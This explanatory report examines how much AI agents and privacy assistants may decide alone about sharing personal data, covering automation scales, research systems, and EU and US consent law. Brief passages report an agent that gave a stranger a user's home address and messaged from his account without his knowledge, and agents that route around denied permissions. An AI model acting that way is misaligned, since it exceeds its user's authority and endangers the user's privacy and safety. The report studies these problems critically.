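# Human Confirmation and Full Automation in AI-Driven Privacy Decisions

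## Privacy decisions and why people hand them to software

A privacy decision is a choice about who may collect, use or receive a person's data, and on what conditions. Booking a flight involves several such choices. Suppose a traveler leaves the booking to an AI agent, a system built on a language model that carries out tasks using tools and the user's data. The agent picks a reservation tool, looks up the traveler's name and birth date in its memory, and needs a card number to pay. It may also need a passport number. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that a reservation tool can request this number unnecessarily, even for a domestic flight. The developer may be dishonest, an attacker may have compromised the tool, or the tool may have a bug. A vague description of the tool's requirements can have the same result, because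 the language model then has to guess which data to send.

Someone or something must decide whether to share each item. The company behind the agent could write one rule for all its customers, such as sending passport details only to recognized airlines. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses this rule to show the limits of the approach, since it fails both travelers who want a specialty booking service to have their passport number and those who never want to share it. The right answer varies from person to person, so the choice falls to the traveler or to software that acts for the traveler. That software can act alone, act and let the traveler object, or wait for the traveler to confirm.

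### Four types of privacy decision

*Automating privacy decisions* (Morel and Fischer-Hübner, 2023) distinguishes permissions, preferences, consent and refusal. For a designer, these differ mainly in whom they bind.

A permission is a setting, enforced by the system, that allows or blocks software's access to certain data. For example, when the location switch on a phone is off, the operating system does not give apps the phone's location. People often grant a permission and legally consent to data processing at the same time, but the two are different. When a banking app forwards account details to make a transfer, the legal ground can be the customer's contract with the bank rather than consent.

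Preferences describe what the user would like, usually in machine-readable form. They are not binding, so a service may disregard them, but they can still be useful. For example, a browser tool called Privacy Bird compared the user's preferences with a website's privacy policy and changed the color, shape and sound of a small bird icon to show whether the two matched.

Consent is a person's legally effective agreement to data processing. Under EU law, it requires a clear affirmative action. The organization that receives the data may use them only for the purposes the person agreed to, and the person can withdraw consent later.

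Refusal covers declining or withdrawing consent, objecting to processing, and opting out. It also has legal effect, because an organization must comply where the law grants the right to refuse.

The types overlap, and a user cannot tell from the interface alone which one they are dealing with. Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control are both browser signals that a person can switch on. Do Not Track never spread widely because no law required websites to respect it, so it remained a preference. Global Privacy Control is enforceable under California's consumer privacy law, which makes it a refusal there, although Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner (2025) note in *SoK* that technically it looks more like a permission.

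A single flight booking can involve all four. The agent's access to the stored passport number is a permission. The user's standing wish that only airlines see the number is a preference, unless the agent's software enforces it. Agreeing to let the airline use the booking for advertising is consent, and withdrawing that agreement a month later is refusal.

### Why deciding by hand fails

Part of the problem is the number of decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that people in the EU spend about 334 million hours a year on cookie banners, the pop-ups that websites use to ask for consent to tracking. The Commission's staff assumed that three quarters of the EU's 450 million people visit 100 websites a month, that 85 of those sites show a banner, and that each banner takes 3.5 seconds. The time per banner is the least certain assumption. Other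 estimates range from two to five seconds, which would lower or raise the total by roughly 40 percent.

This comes to only about an hour a year per person, but 3.5 seconds is far too short to learn what one is agreeing to. In May 2024, Gupta and Campbell (2024), in *The cost of managing your privacy*, had nine people log every website and app they used over 24 hours. The average privacy policy ran to 13,323 words, or 56 minutes at a normal reading speed. Based on word counts, the researchers estimated that reading all the policies a participant met that day would have taken 14 hours on average. Nine people are a small sample, but an older estimate was also high. According to the ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Faith Cranor estimated in 2008 that an average American would need 244 hours a year to read the policies of 1,462 websites,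 at ten minutes a policy.

Changing the settings also takes time. Gupta and Campbell's participants spent an average of 27 minutes over the day finding and adjusting privacy settings, and for more than half of the sites and apps they were not confident that the result matched what they wanted. The one participant in Europe needed about three seconds per website, probably because sites there offered a button to reject all cookies at once. Although this is only one person, the difference suggests that much of the burden comes from how companies design the choice, and that a better button would remove some of it without AI.

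Privacy is usually a secondary goal, as Morel and Fischer-Hübner put it. The user wants to read an article or buy a ticket, and the privacy question stands in the way. People answer it hastily, out of habit, or as a misleading design steers them. Bruegel's *EU data processing consent reform must account for market incentives* (2025), an analysis from a Brussels think tank, argues for letting people set their preferences once, at a time that suits them, when they would be more likely to take the trouble to choose well. Anyone judging an automated system should compare it with the hurried click it replaces, since few people ever make the careful decision that the law is written for.

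### What makes a data flow proper

A designer who hands these decisions to software needs some account of what a good decision is. The most common one in this field is contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer applications, explains that people share data within a context, which has norms about who may receive the data, in what form and for what purpose. Sending sensitive text is a violation only when it breaches those norms. A traveler who gives an airline a passport number for an international flight is acting within them. If the airline then passes the number to an advertising company, the flow is improper because the sender, recipient and purpose have changed, even though the number is no more sensitive than before.

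A list of sensitive data types is therefore a poor guide for an agent. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, reports that Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. Muse accepted an offer, arranged a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying that he was there. Robb knew about none of this. Sellers give buyers their address all the time, and Robb's was presumably the right one to give for a pickup at home, but the problem was that he had not agreed to the meeting.

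Muse did sell the keyboard. Experiments in *PrivacyFlow* (2026) suggest that this is typical of privacy leaks, most of which occurred on steps where the agent completed its task but shared more than the recipient was authorized to know. A designer who tests only whether the agent finishes its task will miss these leaks.

### From browser preferences to agents

Attempts to hand privacy decisions to software go back more than twenty years. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a web standard from 2002, let users state their preferences once so that software could compare them with each site's policy. It was not widely adopted, partly because websites had to publish their policies in a machine-readable form. Smartphones moved the decision into the operating system, which could enforce it. Users at first decided when they installed an app, and later when the app first tried to access the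 data. Researchers then built privacy assistants, software that predicts a user's privacy choices and recommends them or carries them out. Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner searched for work from 2013 onward and found 39 papers that proposed an AI-driven assistant. AI agents now need personal data in the middle of a task, often data that nobody had thought of when the task began.

In November 2025 the Commission revived the idea behind P3P with a proposal that would legally require websites, except media services, to respect the preferences users set in their browsers. The proposal's future is doubtful because EU member states proposed rejecting it on June 18, 2026 (Kollnig, 2026, *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem*).

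### Why phone permissions fit agents badly

Permission at installation works if the developer knows in advance which data the software will need. An agent plans only after it receives the user's request, and it may revise the plan as its tools return results, so there is no list of data to approve at installation. The user can only grant broad access, which usually leads to over-permissioning, or granting access to data that the task does not need. Wu and colleagues still see a use for permission at setup when the user connects an account, such as email, to the agent.

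Asking at first use is better because the user can see what the data are for, but the answer may not apply to later uses. A traveler who lets the agent use a passport number for a flight to Tokyo has not agreed to give it to a hotel the following week.

The remaining option is a prompt for every access. This works for phone apps because each app needs only a handful of resources. An agent may need a dozen pieces of data for one request, such as booking a flight, and approving each of them could take the user as much effort as booking it alone. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia and conclude that explicit consent for every decision would probably lead to habituation, as cookie banners did, with people paying less attention to a prompt as it keeps appearing. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software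 practitioners reported that they clicked through familiar prompts from their own agents and sometimes skipped review when time was short.

A permission covers a resource, such as a folder or a mailbox, while the user cares about the task, so an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user asked for. When a user denies a request, agents look for another way to reach the goal, so the denial may prevent less than the user thinks.

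Products have so far tended toward extremes, even within one company. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. Its agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date.

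### The designer's choices

Designing a system that prompts users sometimes, rather than constantly or never, involves several separate choices. These are best made in order, because each one narrows the choices that follow.

1. The type of decision comes first. An agent that opens a stored passport number uses a permission, while one that accepts an airline's advertising terms tries to give consent for somebody else, and the law leaves much less room for that.

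2. Next is the level of automation. The user can decide unaided. In a semi-automated decision the system proposes and the user confirms, and without this confirmation nothing takes effect. Under full automation the system's decision takes effect without any act by the user at that moment.

3. The default is what happens if the user does nothing. Suppose the request for the passport number arrives while the traveler is asleep. The agent can withhold the number and perhaps lose the fare, or send it and book. An opt-out-only design sends it, because data flow in such a design unless the user objects.

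4. A system that asks only sometimes needs a rule for when to ask. Passing a decision to the user because the system is unsure or the stakes are high is called escalation, and it requires both a prediction of what the user would say and some measure of the possible harm.

5. How to ask includes whether a "yes" holds for this booking or for all later ones, and what the prompt shows. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared a good deal about whether they could reverse an action, and the study suggests that prompts should make this visible.

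6. Last comes how to undo. Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after they had set it. Even a working revocation stops only future access. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that there is "no taking back" data an agent has already seen, and the same goes for anyone to whom the agent has sent them. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that shares the user's address with one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has the address. Where a disclosure cannot be undone, the case for asking beforehand is much stronger.

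## Choosing how much the system does alone

The traveler's agent has found a flight, and the booking form asks for a passport number that the agent has in its memory. In the simplest design, the agent stops at the empty field, and the traveler decides unaided whether to fill it in or give up the booking. A system that does slightly more tells the traveler that the airline wants the number, and perhaps why, without suggesting an answer. The system can also recommend an answer, such as sending the number because the flight is international, and then wait. If the traveler never replies, it does not send the number.

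Beyond this point the system acts on its own. It can announce that it will send the number in ten minutes unless the traveler objects, or send it at once and report afterwards. At the most automated level, it sends the number without telling the traveler, who learns of it from a log, if at all.

### Ten levels and three

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea vehicles, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents, traces today's automation scales back to theirs. In the wording that later authors usually cite, the human does everything at level 1. At level 2 the computer lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them down, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited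 time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and always tells the human afterward. At level 8 it tells the human only if asked, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

Morel and Fischer-Hübner need only three levels for privacy decisions: manual, semi-automated and fully automated. The two scales correspond roughly as follows.

| What the system does | Sheridan and Verplank | Morel and Fischer-Hübner | If the traveler does nothing |
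|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the decision to the user | Level 1 | Manual | The number stays put |
| Notifies | No exact match, closest to level 2 | Manual or semi-automated | The number stays put |
| Recommends and waits | Levels 3 to 5 | Semi-automated | The number stays put |
| Acts unless vetoed in time | Level 6 | Fully automated | The number goes out at the deadline |
| Acts and reports | Level 7 | Fully automated | The number goes out, and the traveler hears of it |
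| Acts silently | Levels 8 to 10 | Fully automated | The number goes out, and the traveler may never know |

The distinction between manual and semi-automated decisions is imprecise. When an app first tries to use a phone's location, the phone shows a permission prompt. Morel and Fischer-Hübner classify this prompt as semi-automated, although the phone only shows it at a suitable moment and recommends nothing. The classification makes little difference, since the user has to act either way.

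### What counts as the user's act

The border between levels 5 and 6 matters much more. The two levels differ in whether anything takes effect without an affirmative act by the user, and interfaces can obscure this.

A message with a ten-minute countdown can have the same two buttons as a request for confirmation, but the system goes ahead if nobody presses either. A traveler who reads the message and decides to let the countdown run out gives the system the same signal as one who is asleep, so silence cannot count as an act. Morel and Fischer-Hübner therefore classify a proposal as fully automated even though it would hold data in escrow for a while to give the user time to object.

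An act can also come long before any data is sent. A person who turns on Global Privacy Control changes one browser setting, and the browser then sends the signal to every site without asking again. Morel and Fischer-Hübner call this manual, which makes sense because the person has already settled the answer for all those sites. They also hold that users should actively enable a predictive assistant before it starts, but a traveler who does so has agreed only to let software decide, and cannot yet know whether it will send their passport number to a hotel in Osaka. A reasonable reading of the test is that an earlier act counts only to the extent that it settled the answer.

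Some prompts let the user choose how many decisions an answer covers. Morel and Fischer-Hübner describe a design by Julio Angulo and colleagues for cases where a website's policy conflicts with the user's stated preferences. The user can accept the mismatch for one transaction or for all future ones. A user who accepts it for all future transactions makes many decisions with one click, and may not remember doing so when those decisions take effect.

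A system that refuses on the user's behalf without asking is also deciding alone. Morel and Fischer-Hübner list the browser tool Consent-O-Matic under full automation because it turns down cookies without asking. An agent that withholds the passport number without telling the traveler has also made a decision, and it could cost the traveler the fare. The law is much more lenient toward automated refusal than automated consent, and the harm from a refusal is usually easier to repair, but neither difference changes the level of automation.

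### Scales made for AI agents

Designers of AI agents are more likely to come across the newer scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which names each of its five levels after the user's role. An operator directs the agent's actions. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval, and may specify beforehand when the agent should make contact. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch.

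These roles describe how a whole task runs, so knowing the role is not enough to tell what happens to a particular piece of data. If the traveler is an approver and has listed "sending identity documents" as a condition for approval, the agent stops and asks before sending the passport number. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of autonomy scales, summarizes the same role differently, as a user who needs to step in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve. Under that definition, an agent with the passport number in its memory would send it without asking, because it has met no obstacle.

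The word "consultant" in a product description can also mislead, because it has nearly opposite meanings on two scales. On the user-role scale, the human is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative. *Defining AI Agents* also covers a scale on which the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a human calls on it.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalog for assessing AI applications, has a four-level scheme that matches the privacy test better. At the two lower levels, the application cannot start further actions or complete a task without human confirmation. At the third, users can correct or override what the application has already done automatically, and at the fourth, it works almost without people. The privacy test's dividing line falls between the second and third levels, which corresponds to the line between Sheridan and Verplank's levels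 5 and 6.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that levels of automation predict much about how people perform, or help anyone design highly automated systems. They write about complex workplaces, but their caution about such scales also applies to privacy. A level specifies who has to act, but not whether the user understands the question or gets a good result.

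A higher level of automation also does not have to mean less human control. Shneiderman (2020) treats the two as separate dimensions and argues for designs that are high on both. Suppose the agent sends the passport number without asking, but only under a narrow rule the traveler wrote, and records every disclosure where the traveler will see it. That traveler arguably has more control than one who must approve an unexplained request just before a fare expires.

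### What researchers have designed

The review by Morel and colleagues offers the best count of privacy assistants by how much control they give users. The reviewers screened 1,697 papers from four databases and kept 33, then dropped 15 after reading them in full and added 21 by following citations, for a total of 39. They rated 24 of the systems on user control. They did not rate the other 15, and could identify where the software would run for only one of those.

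| Does the system require the user to confirm? | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Yes | 16 |
| No | 4 |
| Only in some cases | 4 |
| Not rated | 15 |

Researchers have thus mostly designed assistants that wait for the user. Two of the four systems in the "no" row can also ask for confirmation, depending on their settings. One of these is a tool by Ron Hirschprung and colleagues for sharing files in the cloud, where the options chosen at configuration determine whether the user must confirm. Counting these two with the four that ask for confirmation only in some cases, six of the 24 systems have no single level of automation. Only two systems never ask for confirmation under any setting that the review mentions.

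Users of these systems often have little information when they confirm a decision. Of the 16 systems that require confirmation, five do not inform the user about the data flow, and seven name only the type of data. One adds the purpose, and another adds the organization that receives the data. What the last two disclose is unclear from the review. A traveler who is told only that the data is a "passport number" cannot tell whether it would go to the airline or to an advertising company.

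Even fewer of the 24, just two, let the user revoke a decision inside the assistant, although a phone's own settings may allow it. This gap is odd in systems that act alone, since their users have had no earlier chance to stop a mistake.

These numbers describe research designs and do not represent the market. Only 16 of the 39 papers tested their assistant in a user study, and Morel and colleagues judged 12 of those studies to be of low or very low quality. None of the 39 assistants dealt with consent in the legal sense, worked in a web browser, or used a large language model. The search closed in May 2024, before agents began handling personal data at scale.

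### Three systems that depend on circumstances

*Personalized Privacy Assistants for the Internet of Things* (2018) describes a phone app that Das, Degeling and colleagues built for places full of sensors. Owners of cameras, location trackers and similar devices register them in a directory, and the app shows a visitor which ones are nearby, what they collect and which settings the owner offers. The researchers deployed the infrastructure on two university campuses.

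Morel and colleagues say that confirmation "depends" here, and that for facial recognition a user can only opt out. The original article also describes systems that let people opt in. In its shopping mall example, a marketing camera recognizes visitors' faces until they opt out. In another example, the owner of a clothing shop installs cameras for the same purpose but offers facial recognition as an opt-in. At Carnegie Mellon University, students register their faces with an app that records lecture attendance, and can opt in or out during the semester.

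The app works the same way in all these places, but the camera's owner determines who has to act. The 2018 version, which the researchers call a simple client, made no predictions and changed no settings by itself, though they planned to add machine learning. The app alone would rank near the bottom of the spectrum, as a system that notifies, but the mall's camera recognizes faces without anyone's confirmation, even if a visitor never opens the app. To determine how automated a decision is, a designer has to follow the data from the sensor onward, including through systems that someone else runs.

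*A Hypervisor-Based Privacy Agent for Mobile and IoT Systems* (Klingensmith, Kim and Banerjee, 2019) proposed putting the assistant inside the device. A hypervisor, a layer of software between the hardware and the device's own programs, would receive all data from the camera or GPS receiver before those programs did. It could pass the data on, block or alter it, or substitute invented data. During setup, the user chooses one or more broad profiles. "Camera-shy" can blur or black out faces, and "Secret agent" keeps the user's identity and location from cloud services.

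A third profile, "Laissez Faire", generally places no limits on what apps do with the user's data. It allows full automation, except that the system alerts the user when an app's data use may break the app's own privacy policy. Morel and colleagues single it out as the fully automated profile, but the stricter profiles also let the system act without confirmation. In one scenario, a smart watch keeps uploading its owner's location, which "Secret agent" forbids. The assistant blocks the GPS receiver and then emails the owner, who can unblock it.

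The article's other scenario is harder to classify. A newly installed security camera films its owner, whose face is not yet in the assistant's database. The assistant passes the image to the camera's app and emails the owner to ask whether to pass, blur or block such images in future. The owner chooses to block them. Because a prompt confirms a decision only if the system holds the data back while it waits for an answer, the owner has confirmed how the assistant handles later images but not the first, which it had already passed on.

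The watch scenario shows the safer order, although it leaves the watch temporarily without its location. Both scenarios are hypothetical. Klingensmith and colleagues built prototypes, but the component meant to choose an action passed all data through, and the tests measured delayed and lost video frames rather than privacy decisions.

*A Context-Perceptual Privacy Protection Approach on Android Devices* (Tan, Zhao and Shen, 2018) describes the system that comes closest to working silently. In Morel and colleagues' account, it relies on data such as apps' network requests and on a classifier that runs on a remote server, which the user has to trust. Their review records no way for users to learn about the data flow or revoke a decision. The system leaves the user out by default, but offers settings for "experienced users" who want more say. Only experts are likely to find these settings,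 so the settings should carry little weight in judging how the system treats everyone else.

### One design with two labels

In these three cases, the level of automation changes with the place, the profile or the user's expertise. It can also change from one minute to the next even when all three stay the same. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) designed a system for Android phones to vary the level in this way.

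Wijesekera and colleagues wanted the phone to judge each request by its circumstances, such as whether the app was visible on the screen, instead of reusing the user's first answer. They recorded how apps requested sensitive data from 131 people, over an average of 32 days each, and periodically asked the participants whether they would have allowed a recent request. Participants said they would have blocked 60 percent of the requests they were asked about. The researchers used these answers to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the user would allow or deny a request.

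For each new request, the classifier produces a prediction and a confidence score. If the score is high enough, the phone grants or denies access by itself; otherwise, it asks the user. The aim is to ask rarely while still catching cases where the system might act against the user's wishes.

In 2023 Morel and Fischer-Hübner classed this design as fully automated, although they noted that it prompts the user when uncertain. A 2018 successor, *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, ran such a classifier on the phones of 37 people. In the 2025 review, Morel, Fischer-Hübner and Leonardo Iwaya classed the successor as semi-automated, even though the two designs are closely related.

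The successor differed in some ways and, according to the review, let users revoke decisions. That feature may have influenced the rating but cannot justify it, because users can revoke a decision only after it has taken effect, and confirmation has to come before.

The system is better described as fully automated for some decisions and reliant on human confirmation for others. Suppose a map app on the screen asks for the location, and the classifier is confident that the user would agree, so the phone grants access. That night the same app asks from the background, and the classifier is confident that the user would refuse, so the phone denies access. Both decisions are fully automated. The next day the app asks for the location during a video call, a situation unlike any in the record, so the phone shows a prompt and waits for the user to decide.

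If only one label is possible, "fully automated" is more informative here because it describes most of the decisions. During the 2018 field study, the phones intercepted 5.4 million requests and the participants made 1,159 decisions, or about one for every 4,700 requests. A reader who saw only "requires confirmation: yes" in a table would expect people to make far more of the decisions. The label may be similarly misleading for other systems among the 16 in that row. One of them is SmarPer, whose paper has "automatic runtime-permissions" in its title.

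Consent-O-Matic has the opposite label but a similar structure. It refuses cookies by itself when it can operate the banner. When it cannot, it leaves the banner on the screen, and the user decides manually, as they would without the tool.

### Giving each decision its own level

The level of automation should therefore be set for each kind of decision. Companies already mix levels within one product, as Michael and Roesner found with ChatGPT's chat and agent modes. A useful specification lists the kinds of decision the system will face, defined by data, recipient and purpose, and assigns a level to each. For the flight agent, one entry might let it give the traveler's name to the airline and report afterwards. Another would require it to wait for the traveler's confirmation before giving a passport number to anyone, and a third would leave the advertising terms entirely to the traveler.

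When a classifier chooses between acting and asking the user, the specification also has to include the confidence score at which it may act. This threshold can matter more than anything on the screen. The system asks about every request if the threshold is above any score the classifier can produce, and never asks if it is zero. Between these extremes, a small adjustment can change whether the system asks about thousands of requests, while the interface and the product description stay the same.

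Learning also shifts decisions from the owner to the system, because the classifier becomes confident about more situations as it sees more answers, and so asks less. Klingensmith and colleagues also propose sharing what the system learns across all of a user's devices. When the owner in their scenario allows the watch to use GPS, the security camera at home receives the updated database and retrains its own decision component. The owner's answer about the watch can then affect what the camera does without asking. A reviewer who tested the camera in its first week could get quite different results a few months later, so the test needs repeating.

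The number of prompts is a poor guide to how much the user decides. Wijesekera and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal that would have left 10 percent of permission decisions to the user. They calculate from the rate at which apps request data that such a user would see a prompt every three minutes. At 20 prompts an hour, the user would feel constantly consulted, even though the system would make about 180 other decisions alone in the same hour.

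Anyone evaluating such a system should ask its maker for two counts over the same period: how many decisions took effect, and how many of those waited for the user to confirm them. Both counts should separate grants from refusals and ordinary data from sensitive data, because an agent that asks the user to confirm 95 percent of its disclosures may still share every passport number without asking.

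## Which privacy decisions the law lets software take

The law limits how far a designer can automate privacy decisions. If the airline's booking page asks to use the traveler's data for advertising, EU law lets the flight agent refuse on its own but not agree on its own. This asymmetry comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law. American law sets different limits, partly because it often lets companies use data until somebody objects.

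### Why refusing is easier to automate than agreeing

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Recital 32, part of the law's explanatory preamble, excludes silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as forms of consent.

The leading case concerns Planet49, a German company that ran online prize draws. Its sign-up page had a pre-ticked box allowing advertising cookies. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a box users must untick to refuse does not produce valid consent, according to its press release, *Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent* (2019). According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2019), the court reasoned that nobody can objectively establish whether a person who left the box ticked agreed to the cookies, since that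 person may never have read the text. The court also held that pressing the button to enter the draw was not consent to the cookies, because consent must be specific.

Both points apply to agents. A website's operator cannot tell from an agent's click whether the user decided anything, just as Planet49 could not tell from its ticked box. A traveler who tells an agent to book a flight does not agree to advertising by doing so, and neither did players who entered the draw.

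People can give consent through different kinds of action. According to *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a summary by the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, swiping a bar can count as consent if the page explains what the user is agreeing to by swiping, but scrolling through a page does not.

A person who does nothing has not consented, so software that clicks "reject" leaves the user in the same legal position as silence would. But a company can process some data without consent, for instance on the ground of its own legitimate interests, until the person objects. Software that objects therefore changes the user's legal position, and Article 21(5) expressly lets people object "by automated means using technical specifications." Article 25 also supports this, since it obliges organizations to protect personal data by default.

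Withdrawing consent is the riskiest kind of refusal for software to automate, because it reverses something the user did. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, and the organization must stop the processing once consent is withdrawn. Jenkins and colleagues warn that if a user revokes consent partway through a task delegated to AI agents, another agent further along may continue as if the consent still held.

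Ignoring a cookie banner doesn't protect people everywhere. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a study of web tracking in several countries, counts it as a refusal in Germany and Spain but as opting in in California. An agent that only hides the banner therefore leaves users in California opted in, so a product for all three places has to actively refuse tracking.

### What software may do with each type of decision

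Morel and Fischer-Hübner conclude that fully automated decisions almost always conflict with legal requirements, unless they are refusals.

| Type of decision | What software may do alone | What needs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Revoke or narrow access | Granting access, at least where it implies consent |
| Preference | Make the settings stricter | Making them looser, probably |
| Consent | Time, word and explain the request, and recommend an answer | Agreeing |
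| Refusal | Decline, object or withdraw | Turning the tool on beforehand |

For permissions, the table is sometimes stricter than the law. Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing data. If the airline needs a passport number to carry the traveler abroad, it can usually rely on its contract or a legal duty, and the rule about affirmative acts does not apply. The same is true of a card number for the payment. An agent may therefore be able to fill in many fields of the booking form without giving anybody's consent. It still has to work out which ones, and a passport number for a domestic flight may not qualify. Even if the airline has a lawful ground, that does not mean the traveler wanted the agent to release the number.

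Privacy preferences are not binding, so an assistant that adjusts them breaks no rule on consent. However, Morel and Fischer-Hübner doubt that it should make them more permissive without asking the user, because that is hard to reconcile with the duty to protect data by default.

Software can handle nearly every part of the consent process except giving consent. Morel and Fischer-Hübner describe a prototype in which a television viewer has already consented to recommendations based on viewing habits. The provider later wants to recommend events using a new, sensitive category, an interest in adult films. The system detects the change, explains it and immediately asks for consent again, but the viewer has to answer.

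The requirements are stricter for sensitive data. The EDPB says that health, religious and biometric data generally need explicit consent, such as a written statement or a spoken "yes" that the organization can prove. Even an ordinary request to a flight agent can involve sensitive data, since a wheelchair booking reveals something about health and a special meal may reveal religion.

Refusal is the legally safe option, but it can still be the wrong one for the user. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a 2024 Bitkom Research survey of about 1,000 internet users, in which 24 percent said they accept all cookies, 21 percent reject all and 33 percent customize their choices. A tool that always refuses therefore departs from what many people do. How much that matters is debatable, because banners commonly steer people toward accepting and the survey recorded what people do rather than what they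 want.

Responsibility for the software depends on who runs it and where. Morel and colleagues point out that the GDPR's household exemption may cover a person who runs an assistant on their own device for private purposes, in which case the GDPR does not apply to the assistant's own data processing. The exemption does not cover a company that deploys an agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places responsibility on the organization that deployed the agent, because the agent is not a person.

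### Whether setting up an agent counts as consent

The GDPR can plausibly be read to allow more than this. A user who installs an agent, writes instructions and switches it on has taken an affirmative action, unlike someone who overlooked a pre-ticked box. Recital 32 mentions choosing technical settings as a possible way to consent, and Article 4(11) does not require the act to take place when the data move.

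The argument works for some instructions. Suppose the traveler reads the airline's notice and then writes, "Let this airline use my email address to send me fare offers." The instruction specifies the company, the data and the purpose. When the agent later ticks the box, it carries out a decision the traveler has already made, so there is a good case for treating this as valid consent.

"Accept analytics cookies on news sites" is weaker because it names a purpose but no company, and under the EDPB's summary, people must know who will control the data before they agree. "Accept whatever I would normally accept" fails more clearly because it leaves the company, the data and the purpose to a prediction, and a person cannot be informed about a request that does not yet exist.

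Such precise instructions are hard to write for an agent that plans as it goes, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that the purposes are also hard to specify in advance. Once the agent has found the airline and its terms, it has enough information to ask the traveler a specific question, and asking is then the safer course.

An agent cannot be informed on the traveler's behalf by reading the notice. The GDPR refers to the wishes of the person whose data are at stake, and an agent that has parsed a privacy policy has not told that person anything. Morel and Fischer-Hübner go further and consider automated consent neither informed nor freely given. The claim that it is not freely given is harder to defend, since someone who chose a rule without pressure was free when choosing it. But consent must meet all four conditions, so it is invalid if the person was not informed.

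In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, Freiberger (2026) proposes treating the agent as decision support rather than as a legal proxy. The user sets up a privacy profile, decides the unclear and high-stakes cases, and can review and override the agent's decisions in the rest. The agent also warns the user when even the minimum consent a service demands would be too risky, and suggests alternatives. The design is untested, and Freiberger leaves open who is responsible when the agent misreads a policy.

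Much of the design fits EU law, but the routine cases are a problem. Freiberger suggests that a user who is unconcerned about privacy might want the agent to accept analytics cookies on news sites automatically. The agent is then not supporting the user's decision, because the user makes none. Being able to override the agent later amounts to a right to withdraw consent, which every consent needs anyway. "Decision support" would be accurate if the agent recommended acceptance and waited for the user to decide, or if it only automated refusals.

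An organization that relies on consent, including a website, must be able to prove it. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven browsing agents with human users and found that typing, scrolling and mouse movement reliably distinguish the agents from people. A site could therefore often detect that software clicked "accept," and it would then struggle to show that a person had agreed. But a site that profits from acceptances has little reason to check.

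### What an agent can sign in the United States

Unlike EU consent law, American contract law allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. This rule is in section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, reads it as binding the person the agent acts for, and warns that this person's legal risk grows when a service revises its terms and the agent continues under the old ones.

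That reading is slightly too broad, because Section 14 removes only the defense that no human took part and leaves the rest of contract law in place. The common law of agency also limits what a representative may do. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) applies these limits to AI and argues that an agent wrongs the user when it exceeds its delegated scope, for example by scraping training data for its own provider. Even so, a traveler whose agent clicks "I agree" on an American booking site risks being held to the terms.

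The contrast partly reflects the difference between contract law and consent law, not just the difference between two continents. Contract law protects the airline that relied on the click, while consent law protects the traveler and requires the airline to prove that the traveler consented. California's privacy statute also defines consent as specific and informed, and excludes acceptance of broad terms of use. The same click in California might therefore bind the traveler to a cancellation fee without counting as consent to the use of sensitive data.

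Kadaboina's remedy is for the agent to record which version of the terms it accepted, how it read each clause, and, for each later action, which clause it checked and why it went ahead. The agent could also accept some clauses and dispute others, and the service would then block only the functions that the disputed clauses govern. The record would help a traveler find out what an agent signed, but it would not turn the agent's agreement into the traveler's consent under the GDPR, since it documents the agent's reasoning rather than the traveler's wishes.

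### Browser signals and the trouble with defaults

Much American privacy law lets companies sell a person's data until that person opts out, so opting out is the decision most worth automating there. The first large attempt was Do Not Track, a browser signal that no law required websites to respect. In 2012 Microsoft announced that it would turn the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10. The draft standard required the signal to reflect the user's own preference, and advertising groups refused to honor one that Microsoft had chosen. Roy Fielding, an editor of the standard, wrote a change that made the widely used Apache web server ignore the signal from that browser.

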